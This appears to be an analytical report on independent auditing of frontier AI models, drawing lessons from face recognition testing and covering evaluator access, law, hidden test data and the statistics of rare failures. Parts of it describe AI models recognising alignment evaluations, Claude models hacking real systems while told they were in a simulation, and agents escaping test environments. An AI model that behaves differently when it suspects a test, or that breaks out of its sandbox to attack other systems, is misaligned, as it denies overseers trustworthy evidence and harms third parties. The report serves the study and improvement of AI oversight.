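An evaluator inside a company needs employees who will speak candidly. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged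 open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts of the contact with METR could be partly true, because talking to an evaluator can be part of someone's job even if a particular message breaks a confidentiality rule. To decide between the accounts, outsiders would need to know what the researchers told METR, what OpenAI had authorised them to share and how it had treated similar cases.

Whoever is right, other employees who fear for their jobs will give interviewers safer and less useful answers, and METR's work at Anthropic relied partly on about 15 interviews. Clear written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would protect both them and the company. METR released its test of OpenAI's monitoring systems on 22 October, less than two weeks after the announcement, which suggests that the two organizations were still working together to some extent, or at least still publishing.

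### Models that suspect a test

Even full access to a model has a limit, because the model may notice that it is being tested. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

An alignment evaluation puts a model in a situation where it could misbehave and records what it does. If the model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose that evaluators run 1,000 scenarios and see no misbehaviour. By the usual rule of thumb, the true rate in such scenarios is probably below 0.3%. If they count only the 40 runs (4%) in which the model voiced no suspicion, the upper limit rises to 7.5%. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 40 runs without saying so.

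The 96% figure does not show that suspecting a test changed the model's behaviour. The model might suspect a test and still behave as usual. It might also suspect one nearly as often in real use, in which case the suspicion would not distinguish tests from real work. To find out, evaluators would need the rate in ordinary use and a comparison of the model's behaviour with and without clues that it was being tested.

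A model that often mistakes real situations for tests might also be less careful about the consequences of its actions. In the four incidents with Irregular's tests, Claude models had been told they were in a simulation but were breaking into real systems.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 expert interviews, examines how audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident could all become harder as AI systems improve. Evaluators can rely less on staged scenarios by reading records of real use, but this requires internal access that only the developer can currently give.

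### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Unlike METR or the British and American institutes, the European Commission does not need an invitation to evaluate a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%…*, August 2026). Under the EU's AI Act, it can appoint independent experts for an evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

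The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, but it does not require outside testing. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as run their own tests. They are exempt if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The second exemption is reasonable while few evaluators exist, but it gives companies less reason to help the field grow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused.

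The Commission may soon use its new powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could inspect the finished model but might have no power over the tests during which the hacking happened.

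California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by reporting that it used none. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, though outsiders would struggle to detect one without access to the company's records.

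It also protects employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Private evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so an employee who reports a concern to one may not be protected.

New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Neither state requires an outside evaluation.

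### Proposed levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, offers a way to describe how much confidence an audit can support. Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, founded an institute to promote such audits. Under the paper's broad definition, outsiders with secure access to non-public information check a company's safety and security claims and assess its practices against relevant standards. These practices include how the company uses models internally, how well it protects its information and how it makes safety decisions.

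Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 resembles today's better outside tests, with limited time and access, and they recommend it as the baseline for all frontier developers. Level 2 involves deeper access and is their near-term goal for companies with the most advanced systems. The highest levels are meant to give confidence even if a company might be trying to deceive its auditors, and Level 4 would be strong enough to support a treaty between rival states. Some of the technology for those levels still has to be developed.

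On this scale, METR's October review was probably no higher than Level 1, since the reviewers saw only one document. The November assessment came closer to Level 2 because it included interviews, internal data and several weeks of work on site. Anthropic supplied the evidence in both cases, so neither review could have reliably exposed a company that was hiding data. METR acknowledged in 2025, after an earlier review, that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer who tried to game them.

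## Which audit practices carry over to frontier AI, and which do not

Face recognition and frontier AI are both hard to audit because whoever controls the system usually controls most of the evidence about it. Several practices have helped face recognition auditors overcome this problem, and evaluators already use some of them on frontier models. Others work less well on these models because a general-purpose model differs from a face matcher in ways that affect what a test can prove.

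### Test data hidden from developers

NIST can keep its test photos secret because developers give it their software to run. Frontier developers rarely hand over a model, so an outside evaluator usually sends questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can read them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) warns that the questions could then leak into later training by accident, even if the developer has promised not to keep them. It cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test material in roughly half of 31 models. A model that has seen the questions can score well by remembering the answers, so the case for hidden test data is at least as strong for frontier AI as for face recognition.

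Trask and colleagues tested a way to hide the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator. They used a secure enclave, a chip that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, which both sides check before they send anything. After the evaluator sends the questions and the developer sends the model, the enclave runs the test, returns the overall scores and shuts down.

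In the pilot, evaluators ran private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions about harmful content in the local context. The method is promising, but it depends on the cloud provider and chip maker not colluding. Google supplied both the model and the cloud, so the company with the most to gain from seeing the questions also owned the computers that ran the test. The pilot also used a single Nvidia chip, while the largest models run on many.

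NIST has begun to apply its own practice to AI more widely. In July 2026 it opened a voluntary programme that tests models on sequestered data and publishes the results by model name (NIST, 2026). The programme started with one model and three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. None of the tests measures a dangerous ability. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

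Secrecy also makes a test harder to check. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) cites FrontierMath, a hidden mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until after OpenAI had announced its score, and it later found errors in some of the questions. *M-GATE* (2026), which presents a multilingual benchmark, acknowledges that keeping its test set private makes results harder to reproduce. A second evaluator with access to the questions could catch errors while keeping the questions hidden from developers.

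### Continuous public results by name

A company that tests many versions in private and publishes only the best score will look better than it is. Trask and colleagues cite a frontier developer that tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares models' answers, and then published the top scorer. If all 27 were equally good, chance alone would put the highest score about two standard deviations too high on average.

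NIST's continuous test makes this harder. When it began in 2017, developers could submit an algorithm at most once every 120 days, according to Biometric Update's *NIST to launch ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test*. At that pace, 27 attempts would take more than eight years. Frontier developers change their models too often for a 120-day wait, but an evaluator could accept frequent entries and publish every result.

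Naming companies also seems to make them more likely to act. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic papers, as well as audits by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultants. Only some audits led to changes. Those that named a specific target and made specific demands tended to achieve more, and journalists' audits had the most impact. These are judgments from published documents, with no controlled comparison, and journalists may pick targets where a scandal is already likely. The companies named in *Gender Shades* did improve their products afterwards, which fits the finding about named targets.

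Naming the systems tested poses a risk in frontier AI that barely exists in face recognition. An attacker could use a public ranking of how well models help with cyberattacks to choose one. According to AISI's summary, Canada's AI safety institute proposes being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods but withholding hazardous data and details of how to defeat safeguards. An evaluator could also give the developer a short time to fix a weakness before naming the model.

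### Testing the version and settings in use

The test of the British police database revealed a bias that a test of the supplier's newest software could have missed. Auditors of frontier AI also need to test the system people actually use, but they have many more components to match. A face recognition system has a version number and usually a threshold. A chatbot combines a model with hidden instructions, filters and tools, any of which the developer can change without announcing it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to treat the finding as lapsed when those conditions change.

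An auditor's access also affects what they can learn about the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Counting failures on those inputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible outputs | Better-guided attacks |
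| White-box | All the model's internal workings, and the ability to retrain it | Stronger attacks, study of internal mechanisms, searches for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and the developer's own findings | Tracing problems to their source, designing better tests |

NIST's face recognition tests are black-box, since developers supply neither source code nor training data, yet the tests have found large differences in error rates between demographic groups. They work because a matcher performs one task and NIST has millions of labelled photos. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests of general models miss failures that ordinary test questions do not trigger, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). An auditor with only black-box access also cannot test a filter separately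 from the model behind it, and so cannot tell whether a safe answer came from a safe model or from a dangerous one with a good filter. The filter would offer no protection if somebody stole the dangerous model and removed it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit. It argues that black-box tests work on any type of model and accurately show how the system would behave in practice. That is a good argument for using them to measure failures in ordinary use, provided the auditor gets the same system as customers. It is weaker for worst-case misuse, which requires deeper access to audit because attackers may find inputs that the auditor never tried. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that would let auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it.

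### Results by subgroup

An average can hide a serious problem in frontier AI as easily as it did in the police database, where the software's errors fell mainly on Black women. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites outside research that found safety weaknesses in languages with relatively little training data. Testing a model only in English would miss these weaknesses.

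Reporting failure rates by subgroup takes a much larger test than reporting one overall rate. Suppose an evaluator asks 3,000 questions, 100 in each of 30 languages, and sees no failures. By a rule of thumb, the overall failure rate is probably below 0.1%, but the rate in any one language could still be as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is probably below 0.1% in every language would take 90,000 questions, 3,000 per language.

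The groups to compare are also less obvious for frontier AI. NIST takes sex, age and country of birth from government records, while a chatbot often has little information about its user. Evaluators can still vary the language, the user's stated age or the country a question concerns. As in the Singapore test, a local evaluator can supply questions that a developer elsewhere might not think of.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) is misleading when it states that NIST failed to measure demographic differences in its regular face recognition tests before *Gender Shades*. NIST had reported differences by sex and age in 2003. In its 2017 plan for its continuous test, NIST also promised results by the characteristics of the people photographed, and it planned to measure demographic effects in its 2018 search test. *Gender Shades* may well have made the subject more urgent, since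 NIST's large study of race followed almost two years later.

NIST may be less willing to promote subgroup reporting for frontier AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists as one of the agency's tasks revising its AI risk guidance to remove references to diversity. Removing them doesn't forbid reporting results by group, which NIST still does for face recognition.

### Separate audits of the technology and of its use

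Laboratory tests can measure a face recognition system's errors but not whether a detective checks the match, so police face recognition in Britain is subject to both laboratory tests and inspections. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI audits to cover the whole company, because testing a model alone can lead to wrong conclusions about the risks.

Birhane and colleagues found that most academic audits examined a product, model or algorithm, and only 15 looked at the wider setting in which people use a system. They also found that regulators tend to check procedures more than results. An auditor who checks only procedures could approve a company that follows a bad testing plan.

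Separate auditors must also share results, which did not happen when Britain's data protection regulator audited police face searches. Frontier evaluators could have the same problem if one team tests a model, another reviews the company's safeguards, and confidentiality agreements stop them from sharing results.

Auditing how people use a chatbot is harder than auditing police use of face recognition, because inspectors can visit 43 police forces but not millions of users. Auditors could instead inspect the developer's own use and that of its largest business customers, and check a protected sample of the developer's records for other users. The audit would then include the developer's record-keeping.

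### A legal duty that triggers testing

The *Bridges* ruling placed the duty to check for bias on the police force that used the software, not on the company that made it. The same duty covers other British public bodies, so it would probably apply if one of them used a general-purpose model in decisions about people. The duty would do little about a private customer who used the model to plan a cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits part of government purchasing, particularly for health and defence, which would give developers a commercial reason to accept them.

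In the United States, testing for dangerous abilities is still mostly voluntary. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm or supplement their own work. That leaves companies to decide when an assessment is appropriate. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, objected to companies that "write their own tests" and "grade themselves".

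A law could require audits of every developer, of those that pose the greatest risk, or of those that attract complaints. Raji and colleagues found all three approaches in other industries. They favour a national system for reporting AI incidents, and cite evidence that complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' later inspection results. But they note that people in poorer and minority neighbourhoods report some problems less often. Complaints also miss harms that victims cannot trace, such as when a suspect never learns that police ran a face search or a hacked company never learns that the attacker used AI. Complaints could prompt extra audits, but the most capable models need an audit before release even if nobody complains.

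A law that requires testing also needs to require action on the results, as the British police database showed. For frontier AI, the law would have to state which results should delay a release, or require the company to explain publicly why it released the model anyway.

### Publication outside the control of whoever commissioned the test

Before NIST tests their software, developers agree that the results will be published, so they can't suppress a bad one. This practice is less established elsewhere in face recognition. The Home Office, for example, held the final report on the police database for months before publishing it. In frontier AI, Anthropic could veto one of METR's reviews and redact another.

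Raji and colleagues gather evidence from other industries that money and familiarity affect what auditors report:

- In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them than when the audited firm did.
- Car owners who can choose their own inspectors tend to choose lenient ones.
- In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient towards firms they had inspected before.

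The randomised trial is the strongest of these, and the incentive it tested is the same in AI. Someone can catch a careless pollution auditor by measuring the factory's emissions again, but it is harder to recheck whether a model might misbehave, so auditors' independence matters even more in AI. Independent funding is not enough to secure it. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies but still depends on them for access.

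Raji and colleagues propose a public register with at least a summary of every audit, so that outsiders would know an audit had taken place even if some details stayed secret. They also describe a US accounting rule under which the overseer of audit firms keeps certain faults private if the firm fixes them within a year. A similar rule with a shorter deadline might suit security weaknesses in AI models, because publishing a weakness before it is fixed could help attackers. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in an audit report before publication, but not influence its conclusions, and would give regulators the full text in some cases.

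Government control of publication doesn't guarantee openness. The Trump administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom of information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A government can also choose which developers' flaws to publicize. The task list in NIST's update includes publishing, as appropriate, evaluations of Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points. Requiring the same tests for every model above a certain capability, and publication of the results on a fixed schedule, would leave less room for such choices.

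### Protection for outside testers

*Gender Shades* tested face software without the companies' permission, using access that any customer could buy. Researchers can also buy access to chatbots, but Longpre and colleagues found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most of the sensitive flaws. A researcher who tried to make a model produce dangerous instructions could lose the account they need for other work. Some companies run special access programmes, but Longpre and colleagues say that admission can depend on personal connections.

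Longpre and colleagues want companies to promise two kinds of protection, or "safe harbor". The legal kind would shield good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they follow agreed rules for reporting flaws. The technical kind would protect their accounts from suspension. An attacker could pretend to be a researcher, so the paper suggests that universities or nonprofits vet applicants, or alternatively that companies give suspended researchers a clear way to appeal.

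Part of their evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, which can show that researchers have these fears but not how many studies the fears prevent. Still, the proposal would place little burden on companies if the vetting works. The proposal would not stop a company from withdrawing a product, as IBM did with its public face recognition service.

### Harms without a right answer

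Every comparison in a face recognition test has a right answer, since the two photos either show the same person or do not. Many harms from general-purpose models are harder to define. An answer about how a virus spreads could help a nurse or someone planning an attack, and experts may disagree about whether the model should have given it.

Evaluators often measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model. They might give the same task to people with and without the model and compare the results. For biological weapons, evaluators can't use the real task, so they need a safe substitute, and success at the substitute may not predict success at the real task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) was still a draft open for public comment in late November. Biometric testing, by contrast, has an international standard that defines its error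 rates.

Some frontier AI tests also have clear outcomes. In a hacking exercise, for example, a model either retrieves the protected file or fails to. Face recognition audits, meanwhile, have some uncertain cases, such as mislabelled photos and street alerts that officers never resolved. Where grading requires judgment, evaluators can report how often graders disagree. If two graders disagree on 5% of answers, the test cannot credibly establish a failure rate of one in a thousand.

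### Uses that nobody listed

Face recognition test results do not always carry over from one setting to another. In 2022 the vendor Oosto argued that NIST's test was poorly suited to video surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics vendors Oosto and FaceTec identify limitations to NIST FRVTs*. The problem is greater for a general-purpose model, which has no fixed list of uses and might be used both to write software and to give medical advice.

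ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST sought comments on a four-stage method to help each organisation build its own test. A hospital, for example, could test a model on the kind of patient records it wants summarised. This method carries over NIST's advice that owners should know their algorithm, but it covers only the uses an organisation has planned. To assess the risk of misuse, evaluators can test an underlying ability, such as breaking into a network, without predicting who will use it or why.

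### Models that recognise a test

One recent Claude model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in nearly every case, whereas a face matcher cannot detect that NIST is testing it. Keeping test questions hidden prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but a question it has never seen can still look like a test.

The National Physical Laboratory's street video suggests a partial remedy. Evaluators could replay real tasks from a developer's records, with private details removed, to make the test look more like ordinary work. They could also use white-box access to look for internal signs that the model is treating the task as a possible test. Neither method is certain to work, and both need the developer's cooperation.

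### How many trials a rare failure needs

Even a model that behaves identically in tests and in use may fail too rarely for a small test to detect. Suppose that it fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to 1934.

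NIST has enough data to measure very low error rates, because the photos in its search test make about 625 billion possible pairs. AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests for testing chatbots, has 520 requests. A model that refused all of them could still fail on about 1 in 170 similar requests. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would take a set nearly 600 times as large. AdvBench is still useful for more common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 prompts, and argues that much safety-relevant behaviour occurs at about that rate.

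The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, which is not true of many frontier tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results that developers had reported as zero or nearly zero. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. An Anthropic result counted each task once, however many of its 30 attempts succeeded. Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at each of ten hacking tasks and never succeeds. Treating these as 300 independent trials gives an upper bound of 1% on its success rate. But if success depends mainly on the task, the evaluator has only ten observations, and the model might still solve up to 26% of similar tasks. The paper adds that a reported 0% does not even establish that there were no failures unless the number of trials is also reported.

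Many of NIST's comparisons share a face, so they are not fully independent either. The more serious difference is that an attacker does not choose requests at random. If one attempt in 100,000 gets past a safeguard, a program that makes 100,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. False matches are common in a large gallery for the same reason. A developer can limit the number of attempts or block suspicious accounts, so an audit should test those defences as well as the model.

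Researchers have proposed ways to learn more from a test of practical size. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each request is to produce a harmful answer, even if no harmful answer appears during the test. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows, and used this pattern to forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many requests. At that limit, a test of 300 requests could support a forecast for 300,000. The forecast could still be wrong, for example if users started asking for something new.

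*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a guarantee about a narrower question, the chance that the next request will cause a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. Testers update an upper limit on that chance as they go and stop once it falls below a level they chose beforehand. The guarantee holds only if the test requests are a random sample of the requests the system will receive in use. A company could come close to this for a customer service chatbot with years of records. It would be much harder for a new general-purpose model, because no records of its use exist until after release.
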